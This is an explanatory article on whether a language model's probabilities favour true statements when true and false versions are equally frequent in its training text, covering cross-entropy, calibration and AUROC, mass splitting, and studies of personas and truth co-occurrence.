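# Whether language model probabilities track truth when true and false statements are equally common in training data

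## What does it mean for a model's probabilities to track truth?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it by running it over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to the words that actually follow. Nobody tells it which sentences are true, yet trained models tend to give true statements more probability than false ones. The obvious explanation is that people write the true version more often. Text in which the true and false versions are equally common makes it easiest to see whether anything besides frequency favours the truth.

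Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on text written so that true and false statements were equally common. One sample problem asks for the simplest form of 3(2x + 5) − 4x. Each problem appears twice in the training text. This one appears once with the right answer, 2x + 15, and once with a slip in the last step that gives 2x + 11. The problem is the prompt and each answer is a completion. The two answers are rival completions because they cannot both be true. Algebra needs only a simple rule for truth, that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, which Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) also use in *Truthful AI*, their proposal for truthfulness standards.

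Now suppose the trained model gives the right answer, 2x + 15, a probability of 0.44 and a wrong answer, 2x + 11, a probability of 0.40. In one sense these probabilities track truth, because the right answer gets the higher one. But the wrong answer gets nearly as much, and we wouldn't want to read 0.40 as "quite possibly correct". To interpret these probabilities, it helps to know where they come from.

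### How a model scores a whole answer

Models work in tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, sometimes a single character. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and whatever tokens have already appeared. The probability of a longer string is the product of these next-token probabilities. With invented numbers, and with the answer cut into three tokens ("2x", "+", "15"), the calculation runs:

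$$P(\text{2x + 15} \mid \text{prompt}) = 0.90 \times 0.98 \times 0.50 = 0.441$$

Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers usually add logarithms instead:

$$\ln 0.90 + \ln 0.98 + \ln 0.50 = -0.1054 - 0.0202 - 0.6931 = -0.8187$$

which is the natural logarithm of 0.441. The false answer starts with the same two tokens and differs only in the last. If "11" gets 0.45 where "15" got 0.50, the false string has probability 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.45 = 0.397 and log-probability −0.9241. The remaining 0.16 or so goes to all the other strings the model could produce. As Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out, the probabilities of whole strings and the next-token probabilities are two descriptions of the same thing, so any model that predicts the next word also scores complete statements.

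A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which is greater than one, so shorter strings tend to get more probability whatever they assert. In one of Krestnikov's corpora, where the false answers followed consistent wrong rules, the false completions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter than the true ones, and the true side got slightly less than half of the probability. Krestnikov attributed this shortfall to the simplicity of the false rules in an earlier draft, but has since withdrawn that explanation and now attributes it to length, because roughly half of it disappears when only answers of equal length are compared. Some measures avoid the length problem by averaging the log-probability per token, but that average does not correspond to any string's probability.

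The other difficulty is that one answer can take many forms. "15 + 2x" and "2x + 15" are equally correct, and the model splits its probability between them. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it, so the probability of any single string is only a lower bound.

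This applies most clearly to a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained further on instructions or feedback. Later training rewards things other than predicting text, and it changes the probabilities for reasons unrelated to how often a statement occurred.

### Calibration and discrimination

We can't tell from a single algebra problem whether 0.44 was a good probability. We need many statements, and we must check two things.

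A score is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of correct answers, so that answers with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time. The standard example, which Kalai and Vempala take from the statistician Dawid, is a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Discrimination is how well a score ranks true statements above false ones, and depends only on the order of the scores.

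The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the statements into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the fraction of statements that are true, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. If you draw one correct and one incorrect item at random and bet that the correct one has the higher score, AUROC is how often you win. A tie counts as half a win, so a score that carries no information gets an AUROC of 0.5.

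Here are ten statements with three made-up scores.

| Statement | True? | Two-level score | Constant score | Tiny score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | yes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0006 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | no | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 7 × 8 = 56 | yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0010 |
| 7 × 8 = 54 | no | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| The symbol for gold is Au | yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0009 |
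| The symbol for gold is Ag | no | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0004 |
| A spider has eight legs | yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0008 |
| A spider has six legs | no | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Mars is the fourth planet from the Sun | yes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0007 |
| Mars is the fifth planet from the Sun | no | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| **ECE** | | 0.10 | 0 | 0.499 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The two-level score puts five statements at 0.9, of which four are true, and five at 0.3, of which one is true. In each group the score exceeds the fraction of true statements by 0.1 (0.9 against 0.8, and 0.3 against 0.2), so the ECE is 0.1. For AUROC, there are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to pair a true statement with a false one. The true statement scores higher in 16 pairs, the same in 8 and lower in 1 (Canberra against Sydney). Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.3 as 0.2 would reduce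 the ECE to zero. The AUROC would stay at 0.80 because the order of the statements would not change.

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since half of the statements with a score of 0.5 are true, but it can't distinguish true statements from false ones. Kalai and Vempala give the similar example of a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning and is "trivially calibrated". The tiny score ranks every true statement above every false one, but it is poorly calibrated because, taken at face value, it makes each statement almost certainly false. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) warns that a model can get a perfect AUROC even if its confidences never exceed one in a thousand.

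Real confidence scores can also be well calibrated but poor at separating true statements from false ones, or the reverse, though the contrast is less clear-cut. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of getting a factual confidence score from language models, on true and false statements in eight languages. In English, maximum sequence probability had an ECE of 0.12, among the lowest, but an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. The plain negative log-likelihood of the statement had a much worse ECE, 0.29, but a much better AUROC, about 0.73. The 0.29 depends partly on how the researchers rescaled the log-likelihood, which is not a number between 0 and 1. They mapped it linearly onto that range to compute an ECE, and a different mapping would give a different ECE.

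That caveat applies generally. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that ECE treats a score as a probability of being correct, but a score built from token probabilities need not be one. The 0.441 in the algebra example is the probability that a certain string comes next. We can treat it as a probability of being right only if we also assume that the text that comes next is right at about that rate.

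AUROC also has a drawback when the scores are string probabilities, because it compares statements that answer different questions. Suppose a model gives 0.020 and 0.010 to the true and false answers to one question, and 0.0004 and 0.0002 to the true and false answers to another whose answers are longer. The true answer gets the higher probability for both questions. But the true answer to the long question (0.0004) scores below the false answer to the short one (0.010), so the AUROC over the four statements is 0.75. Comparing true and false answers under the same prompt is an easier test, and often a more sensible one.

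### Three kinds of balance

"Half true, half false" can describe quite different arrangements.

In question-level balance, every question occurs equally often with a true and a false answer. The algebra example comes from a corpus of this kind, for which Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems and included each one twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. A model that only reproduced what it had seen after a given prompt would give each answer half the probability.

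In corpus-level balance, half of the statements are true, but each question appears with only one answer. Krestnikov also built corpora like this. A model that reproduced such a corpus would assign all the probability to the recorded answer, right or wrong. The 50% applies only to a new problem, where it is the chance that an answer drawn from the same source is correct. Corpus-level balance is therefore a weaker condition than it sounds, because it removes the overall advantage of truth but leaves each individual statement, true or false, without a competing answer.

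A test set can be half true and half false whatever the mix in the model's training data. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on artificial sequences and varied how often the sequences were true, but they always trained and tested their truth detectors on a set that was half true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a classification task in which half the examples are valid and half are errors, but assumes that the text the language model learns from contains no errors.

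Calibration still depends on the distribution of questions in the test set, as Nakkiran and colleagues stress. For example, a constant score of 0.5 has an ECE of 0 on a balanced test set but 0.3 on one that is 80% true. Its AUROC is 0.5 on both.

### Three questions about the probabilities

When the training data is balanced at the question level, we can ask whether the model's probabilities match the text, whether they match how often its answers are right, and whether they rank the true answer first. These are separate questions, not stricter and looser versions of one, and they can have opposite answers.

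Pretraining aims to match the training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a base model as an approximation to the distribution of that text, and by that standard a false sentence that people often write should get a high probability. Evans and colleagues quote an answer from GPT-3, a model from 2020, that predicts seven years of bad luck after a mirror is smashed. They suspect that the model made such mistakes because it was good at imitation, though they call the argument speculative. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, argues on similar grounds that the norms that tie a person's degrees of belief to the truth do not always apply to a pretrained model that only models the distribution of words.

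The word "calibration" is confusing here because authors use it for both of the first two questions. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated when the pieces of information it generates with a given probability make up about that fraction of naturally occurring language, which is agreement with the text. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning, and check whether the most common answer is right as often as its share of the samples suggests. This is agreement with the rate of being right, the sense defined above. These two kinds of agreement will often occur together when the text is mostly accurate, but nothing guarantees it when half the text is false.

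A final hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a corpus has question-level balance and a model divides all its probability between the two answers it has seen, in the same proportion for every problem.

| True answer / false answer | Distance from training frequency | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0 |
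| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 |

A model that splits its probability evenly between the true and false answers matches the text perfectly and is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish true from false. If it instead gives the true answer a probability of 0.51 on every problem, it ranks every problem correctly and still matches the text very closely, but it is badly calibrated because the answers it puts at 0.51 are always right. If it gives the false answer 0.51 each time, it matches the text equally well but gets every problem wrong. Real models are less uniform, but the table shows why a model can rank answers well on balanced data while its probabilities stay close to the training frequencies, and why the direction of a very small shift matters so much.

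## What does the training objective predict when true and false statements are equally frequent?

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce its cross-entropy loss. At each point in the training text, the model assigns a probability to the text that comes next, and the loss at that point is the negative logarithm of that probability. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over the corpus. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.693 and 0.01 gives 4.605. From this definition we can calculate, without training a model, which probabilities minimise the loss on a balanced corpus.

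### One true answer and one false answer

Take the algebra problem again, and suppose that the right answer, 2x + 15, and the wrong answer, 2x + 11, each follow the prompt half of the time. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the right answer. No third string ever appears, so any probability on one would be wasted, and the wrong answer gets 1 − q. The average cost is

$$L(q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-q)$$

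The minimum is where the derivative is zero:

$$L'(q) = -\frac{1}{2q} + \frac{1}{2(1-q)} = 0$$

This holds only if q = 1 − q, so q = ½. The loss grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1, so q = ½ is a minimum.

| Probability of the right answer | Cost when the right answer follows | Cost when the wrong answer follows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.6931 |
| 0.51 | 0.673 | 0.713 | 0.6933 |
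| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.7136 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 1.2040 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 2.3076 |

A model that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a low loss when that answer follows, but the wrong answer follows just as often, and the loss is then 2.303. Confidence in the right answer therefore raises the average loss on this corpus, and equal confidence in the wrong answer raises it by the same amount, because swapping the two answers leaves the formula unchanged.

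The loss is also flat near its minimum, so moving the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only about 0.0002. The derivation therefore gives a strong reason to doubt that a model will assign 0.9 to right answers, but only a weak reason to doubt that it will assign 0.51. Assigning 0.51 to every right answer would be enough to rank them all first.

### Any number of answers

Nothing here depends on there being only two answers. Suppose several completions follow a prompt, the i-th with frequency p_i, and the model gives it probability q_i. Then

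$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = H(p) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first term, H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i, is the entropy of the text, which the model can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies. It is never negative. Because ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1,

$$-\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i q_i - 1 \;\le\; 0$$

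So the loss is lowest only when every q_i equals p_i. This is called frequency matching, because the model gives each completion a probability equal to its frequency after that prompt in the training text.

Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, applies the same argument to a whole corpus. He sorts the text into distinct contexts and shows that the loss equals the entropy only if the model reproduces the next-token frequencies for every context. In his example, the context "She is excellent at her role as a" might be followed by "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" and "mother" at different rates.

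That result concerns single tokens, but *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) gives the same decomposition for complete sequences. The two results are consistent because a string's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Both answers to the algebra problem begin with "2x" and "+", so a frequency-matching model gives those tokens a probability of 1 and splits its probability evenly at the third token, which gives each answer a probability of 1 × 1 × ½ = ½. Krestnikov's training examples are longer because they show the working before the answer, but the true and false versions still split at only one place, the end of the line that simplifies 6x + 15 − 4x. If that line ends in 2x + 11, the answer line repeats it.

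These formulas have no term for truth. If 70% of the answers after a prompt in the training data were wrong, the optimal model would put 70% of the probability on wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list this "garbage in, garbage out" effect among the causes of error in base models and consider it too obvious to need formal treatment.

### Calibrated but uninformative

When each problem has one true and one false answer that are equally frequent, a model that has matched those frequencies gives every answer a probability of 0.5. Like the constant score in the table of ten statements, it has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model that gave every right answer a probability of 1 would also have an ECE of 0, but it would separate true from false perfectly. Perfect calibration alone is therefore no evidence that a model's probabilities separate true from false.

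Expected calibration error (ECE) can even give a better score to a less informed forecaster. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities vary between 1/3 and 2/3. One forecaster reports each probability exactly, and another always reports 0.5. The exact forecasts are all different, so each sits alone in its bin, where the observed rate can only be 0 or 1. The exact forecaster's measured ECE is therefore at least 1/3, while the constant forecaster's is close to 0 on a large sample. Wider bins would help the exact forecaster here, but Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the error on ECE or the other standard calibration measures.

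Pretraining encourages calibration to the training text, which is not the same as calibration to truth. Kalai and colleagues take all the strings that a model scores above some threshold, multiply their probabilities by a common factor and renormalise. The loss changes at a rate equal to the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it. At a minimum of the loss, this gap must be zero, or rescaling would lower the loss. A model that gives every string the same probability also has a gap of zero, even though it contains no information about the language.

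Nakkiran and colleagues make a similar argument about the meanings of answers. A model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but only 60% accurate could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence, and they assume that pretraining makes such easy improvements. "Accurate" here means agreeing with the reference answers in the data. When those answers are true, training pushes the model's confidence towards the rate at which it is right. In a balanced corpus, half of the reference answers are false, so a model that gives the true answer a probability of 0.7 could reduce its loss by lowering that probability to 0.5.

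*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71. Lowering the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers would also mean withholding 52% of the correct ones. If every answer scores 0.5, withholding answers this way can't lower the error rate, because any threshold keeps all the answers or none.

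### When the errors differ from one another

So far the wrong answer has always been the same string, but mistakes usually vary. Suppose the algebra problem occurs eight times in the training text, four times with the correct answer, 2x + 15, and once each with the wrong answers 2x + 11, 2x + 5, 2x + 8 and 10x + 15. True and false answers are still equally common, but a model that matches these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.125 to each wrong one.

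The right answer is four times as likely as any single wrong answer, so it ranks higher in every pairwise comparison, and the model outputs it if it always takes the most likely next token. True and false answers still each have half of the total probability. The difference comes from mass splitting, in which the false half is divided among many strings, making each less likely than the single true string.

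Mass splitting changes the usual measures, even though the model treats truth the same way as before. If we score all five strings for every problem, the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 1. The ECE worsens from 0 to 0.2, because answers with probability 0.5 are now always right and answers with probability 0.125 are always wrong. Both measures change only because the errors in the text are now spread across different wrong answers instead of repeating the same one.

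Two measures respond to this in opposite ways. Pair accuracy is the fraction of pairs in which the model finds the correct completion more likely, per token, than one incorrect completion. Aggregate share compares the correct completion with the entire false side:

$$\text{aggregate share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

where the sum runs over every false completion that the error generator (the program that writes the mistakes) can produce. The table shows both for a frequency-matching model when the true string has half of the occurrences and N equally common false strings of the same length divide the other half.

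| N | Each false string | True string's share against one false string | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | tie | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.800 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.909 | 100% | 0.5 |

The third column is N/(N + 1), so comparing the true string with just one false string produces an apparent preference for truth that grows with the variety of the errors. Krestnikov found that pairwise measures overstated models' preference for correct answers three- to fourfold, and introduced the aggregate share to remove this effect.

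Pair accuracy also depends on string length, because it averages log-probability over tokens. In the N = 4 case, the log-probabilities of the true and false strings are −0.693 and −2.079, so a false string would score higher than the true one if it had more than three times as many tokens.

The prediction also depends on what "equally frequent" means. If each of the four wrong answers occurred as often as the right one, all five would get a probability of 0.2. With K such errors per problem, frequency matching gives correct answers a total share of 1/(K + 1), so 0.5 is the right baseline only when correct answers are as common as all wrong answers combined.

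A model can split probability among several wrong answers to a problem even if the training text contains only one. In Krestnikov's main corpora, each problem has one right answer and one wrong one. A model that had memorised every problem would give each answer 0.5, with no splitting. But a model might instead learn what slips look like, and that half of the answers contain one, without memorising which slip goes with which problem. It would then spread the 0.5 for wrong answers over all the plausible slips, so the right answer would be more probable than any single wrong one. The aggregate share is 0.5 in both cases because it counts every possible slip, including those that never occurred with that problem.

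The aggregate share has its own limits. It is a ratio, so a model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.02 and all the wrong answers a combined 0.02 would also score 0.5. It requires a complete list of possible errors, which is available when a program generates the algebra mistakes but generally not for ordinary prose. It also sums probabilities only over false answers, which is fair if each correct answer is written in just one way in the corpus. If correct answers vary in wording, the measure has to sum their probabilities too, as Nakkiran and colleagues do when they add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning.

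This advantage of a true string over each false one doesn't reflect a preference for truth, because it reverses when the true answers are more varied than the false ones. Suppose a corpus contains many requests to name a country that borders Germany. Half of the answers are spread evenly over the nine correct countries, and the other half all name Hungary, which doesn't border Germany. Frequency matching gives Hungary a probability of 0.5 and each correct country about 0.056, so the wrong answer is nine times as likely as any correct one.

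The advantage can still be used to rank answers, and Krestnikov also accepts pair accuracy as a measure of how a model ranks them. Many questions have one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Someone who wants to pick out the right answer need not care whether it ranks higher because the model treats truth specially or because the errors differ from one another. The correct answer can rank first even when most answers are false. If a fraction t of the answers are correct and the rest are split equally among N errors, the correct string is the most likely one whenever t is greater than 1/(N + 1). With four kinds of error, t must exceed 20%.

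The correct answer's higher ranking depends on the errors being diverse, however. If 40% of the answers are correct, 45% repeat one popular misconception and 15% are assorted slips, the misconception gets the highest probability. If the errors are coherent, meaning they all follow one wrong rule, each problem has a single false answer. When true and false answers are equally frequent, they get the same probability, so ranking them can't show which is true.

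### Where the derivation stops

A model minimizes its loss on prompts that occur in the training text by matching the frequencies of their continuations, but a real model can only approximate this. Its last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores into probabilities that are always greater than zero. Thrampoulidis points out that a model with finite weights therefore leaves some probability on continuations that never occurred, which keeps its loss above the theoretical minimum. He works out when training can bring the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum, though only for a simplified model in which the representations of the contexts are fixed. Kalai and colleagues add that matching the underlying distribution of language exactly would take an impractically large amount of training data.

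The derivation does not cover prompts that the model has never seen. A model with more parameters than it needs to fit the training data can reach the same training loss with infinitely many settings of its weights, and these can produce different probabilities on new prompts. For example, one model could store a table of 5,000 problems with two answers each, while another learns to do algebra and to make a mistake half of the time. Both could have the same training loss. On a new problem, the model that learned algebra would give the right answer a probability of about 0.5, while the model with the table might give it almost any probability.

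This complicates the baseline of 0.5 on new problems, which assumes that the model can work out the right answer. Krestnikov warns that an aggregate share below the baseline may reflect incompetence, so only a share above it is unambiguous. A preference for truth could also arise most easily on new problems. Correct answers all follow from the same rules, whereas random errors have to be memorised one by one, and Krestnikov hypothesised that models would favour whichever is easier to compress. The derivation neither supports nor excludes this hypothesis.

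Even on familiar prompts, other parts of the corpus can affect the model's probabilities. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus with the sentence "Brand A shoes are red" a thousand times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". It argues that a model may ignore the brand and associate shoes with red. The sentences about Brand A would then affect the model's answer about Brand B, so a model might not give the true and false answers to a question equal probabilities even if both were equally common in the corpus. Small imbalances may also grow. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of recommendation systems built on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. It finds that these systems can magnify small differences in popularity into large differences in what they show to users.

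The prediction of ½ depends on true and false statements being equally frequent after the same context, which includes all the preceding text and not just the question. Suppose a question occurs equally often in textbooks, where 90% of the answers are right, and on a forum, where 10% are. Right and wrong answers are then equally common across the corpus. But if the preceding text reveals the source, a model that matches the frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in textbooks and 0.1 on the forum, and its average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.325. This reduction is much larger than the 0.0002 difference in loss between predicting 0.51 and 0.50, so training strongly favors using such a cue if the model can detect it.

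## Can cues in the surrounding text tip the balance towards the truth?

In the textbook and forum example, textbooks give the true version of a claim 90% of the time and the forum gives it 10% of the time. A model can match both rates only if it can distinguish textbook text from forum text.

Text seldom comes with a label for its source, so the model has to rely on hints. Suppose the two sources are equally large, and 80% of the textbook passages but only 20% of the forum posts have a formal style. A formal passage then comes from a textbook with probability 0.8, and the best prediction for the true version is

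$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Earlier statements in the same passage are hints too. Suppose the model can already classify an earlier statement as true or false, and each statement in a passage is independently true with a probability that depends on the source. A true statement is nine times as likely in a textbook as on the forum, so after one true statement, the probability that the source is a textbook rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

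| What comes before the claim | Chance that the source is a textbook | Best probability for the true version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A formal style | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| One true statement | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Two true statements | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| One false statement | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| The name of the textbook | 1.00 | 0.90 |

These shifts cancel out over the corpus. If c stands for the context, then

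$$\sum_c P(c)\,P(\text{true} \mid c) = P(\text{true}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so whatever the true version gains in some contexts it loses in others. A cue can still help someone who uses the model, because their prompts need not resemble the training text. If 90% of their prompts are formal, the true version gets 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26, or about 0.69 on average. It would get 0.31 if 90% of them were informal.

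### Personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that something like this happens in real models. They call each source of text an agent, and a group of agents with similar features a persona. On their hypothesis, a model infers from the context which persona is writing and continues the text as that persona would. They add that this can separate truth from falsehood only if truthful agents share features that the model can detect.

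To test this, they trained a small transformer from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation began with an agent's name, followed by two numbers joined by an invented operator. Every operator had two meanings, and the researchers randomly chose one to count as true. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. Agents A and B used the true meaning at rates between 80% and 100%, and agents C and D at rates between 0% and 20%. These ranges center on 90% and 10%, so the setup is almost the same as the textbook and forum example, with the source named every time. All four agents contributed equally, so about half of the answers to each question were true.

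In this experiment Joshi and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal activations whether its next answer would be true, and tested it on operators that the probe had not seen. The probe did better than in a comparison corpus where each agent was truthful on a different set of operators, for every number of operators they tried, from 8 to 20. However, the comparison corpus may also have contained a smaller share of true answers. If the sets don't overlap, at most one agent in four is truthful on any operator, and true answers make up at most about 30% of the text instead of half.

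A second experiment measured the probabilities themselves, with seven agents and four operators. In the training text, agents A, B and C used all four operators. Agents D, E, F and G used only the first three, and were truthful on none, one, two and all three of them respectively. The experiment tested what the model would predict when these four agents used the fourth operator.

In one version of the corpus, A and B were truthful on everything and C on nothing. The model then gave the true answer a higher probability the more truthful the agent had been, and it answered truthfully for G and falsely for D. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on two operators, with little overlap. The probabilities then showed no clear pattern, and the model answered falsely for G, the most truthful of the four. Joshi and colleagues explain that G most resembled A, which was also truthful on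 the first two operators but false on the fourth.

Frequency can't explain the difference between the two versions. In both, two of the three agents that used the fourth operator in training were truthful on it, so about 63% of the answers were true on average. In the second version, the resemblance to A outweighed that majority and led the model away from the truth.

The random choice of meanings also limits what we can learn about truth from the arithmetic. If we swapped the true and false labels, the balanced corpus of the first experiment would have the same structure, with two agents on each side. A model could learn that the agents fall into two groups, but nothing in the text would indicate which group was right.

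Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of the paper, also tested whether the model computes only the answer it is about to give. For the four agents D to G, probes on the last layer recovered the true answer for 92% to 100% of the equations with the unseen operator, and the false answer for 79% to 96%. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only 45% to 48% and 24% to 25%. The model apparently computes both answers and outputs the one that fits the agent.

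The evidence from a full-sized model is less direct. Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca, a model further trained to follow instructions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. A probe given only the question could predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of about 0.65. This was better than random guessing, as were the probe's results within five of the six largest question categories. The probe must therefore have used something about the question, which Joshi and colleagues suggest is its style or a false assumption in it.

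They also trained Alpaca further on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that were factually unrelated. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on false answers reduced it to 10%. Training on two ordinary question sets of the same size left it at 24% and 38%, so practice at answering questions was not enough to produce the gain. A single mechanism that controls truthfulness across topics would explain these results, but so might a habit specific to the test, such as answering "no", which the paper warns is often correct in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, with a margin of error of more than 10 points on each figure. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%. The evidence that the effect carries over to a new test is therefore stronger for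 training on false answers than for training on true ones.

### Earlier statements as a cue

A persona needs some recognisable feature, such as a name or a style. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* instead relies only on the truth of the preceding statements, as in the middle rows of the table above. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones.

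The paper's evidence comes from a corpus of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled each event by whether it happened. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were certainly false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The observed rate was 0.09%, about twice as high.

This is weak evidence about false claims because the labels concern events, and an accurate sentence can mention an event that didn't happen, as in "the strike did not go ahead". The effect is also small in absolute terms. When one event is false, the chance that a second is also false is only about 4% (0.09% divided by 2.1%). One false event in a news article would therefore justify only a slight change in what a model predicts next.

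The paper's toy experiment makes the connection much stronger. Each training sequence contains two facts, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both facts are right, and otherwise the sequence has two attributes drawn at random. A model that has memorised the facts can predict the second one better if it checks whether the first one was right. With a long list of possible attributes, the reduction in loss from doing so approaches

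$$H(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it equals 0.693, and falls to 0.056 at ρ = 0.99. The incentive to track whether the preceding text is true is therefore strongest when true and false sequences are equally common.

The main experiments used ρ = 0.99, so they did not test balanced data. Even ρ = 0.5 would not have created a tie between rival answers, because the false attributes are random errors. With 512 attributes, the right one would appear about 50% of the time and each wrong one about 0.1% of the time. The paper acknowledges that "truth" in its setup just means the most frequent attribute for a subject. If one false attribute were as common as the true one, this definition would not pick out either.

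The one-layer transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and it then gave the right second attribute a probability close to 1 even in false sequences. A linear boundary between true and false sequences appeared in its activations only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to lower the probability of the right attribute when the first fact was wrong.

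A simplified version of the model, which the paper analyses mathematically, shows how this can work:

1. The model combines the first subject with the attribute that follows it. If the two match, parts of their internal representations cancel, which leaves a shorter vector than a mismatch does.
2. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length. This magnifies the rest of the vector, including the prediction for the second fact, more after a match than after a mismatch.
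3. The model is therefore confident about the second fact after a true first fact and less confident after a false one.

Transformers with up to nine layers, trained on simple English sentences paired in the same way, went through the same two phases. The researchers then tested Llama-3-8B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, on sentences about the languages that people speak. After two false sentences, the right answer in a third was 4.55 times less likely than after two true ones. The researchers could raise that probability again by adding the average difference between the activations for true and false statements to the model's activations. This doesn't settle whether such directions can be used to detect truth in practice.

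The Llama result fits the hypothesis and shows that the cue can shift probability towards the truth or away from it. The model presumably contained the same information about languages in both conditions, but its probability for the true answer depended heavily on the surrounding text.

### Conflicting biographies without a cue

In the studies above, the text contains cues the model can use to choose between conflicting statements. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, come closer to removing such cues. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had one biography each, and the other half had two, which disagreed about the person's university or employer but did not differ in style or source. Each version appeared once, so the competing answers to each question were equally common.

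Pham and colleagues further trained four existing models, with between 1.2 and 4 billion parameters, on this text and then prompted them with the start of each biography. Depending on the model, they produced the second version for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people. Random choice would give 500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so neither version had a detectable advantage.

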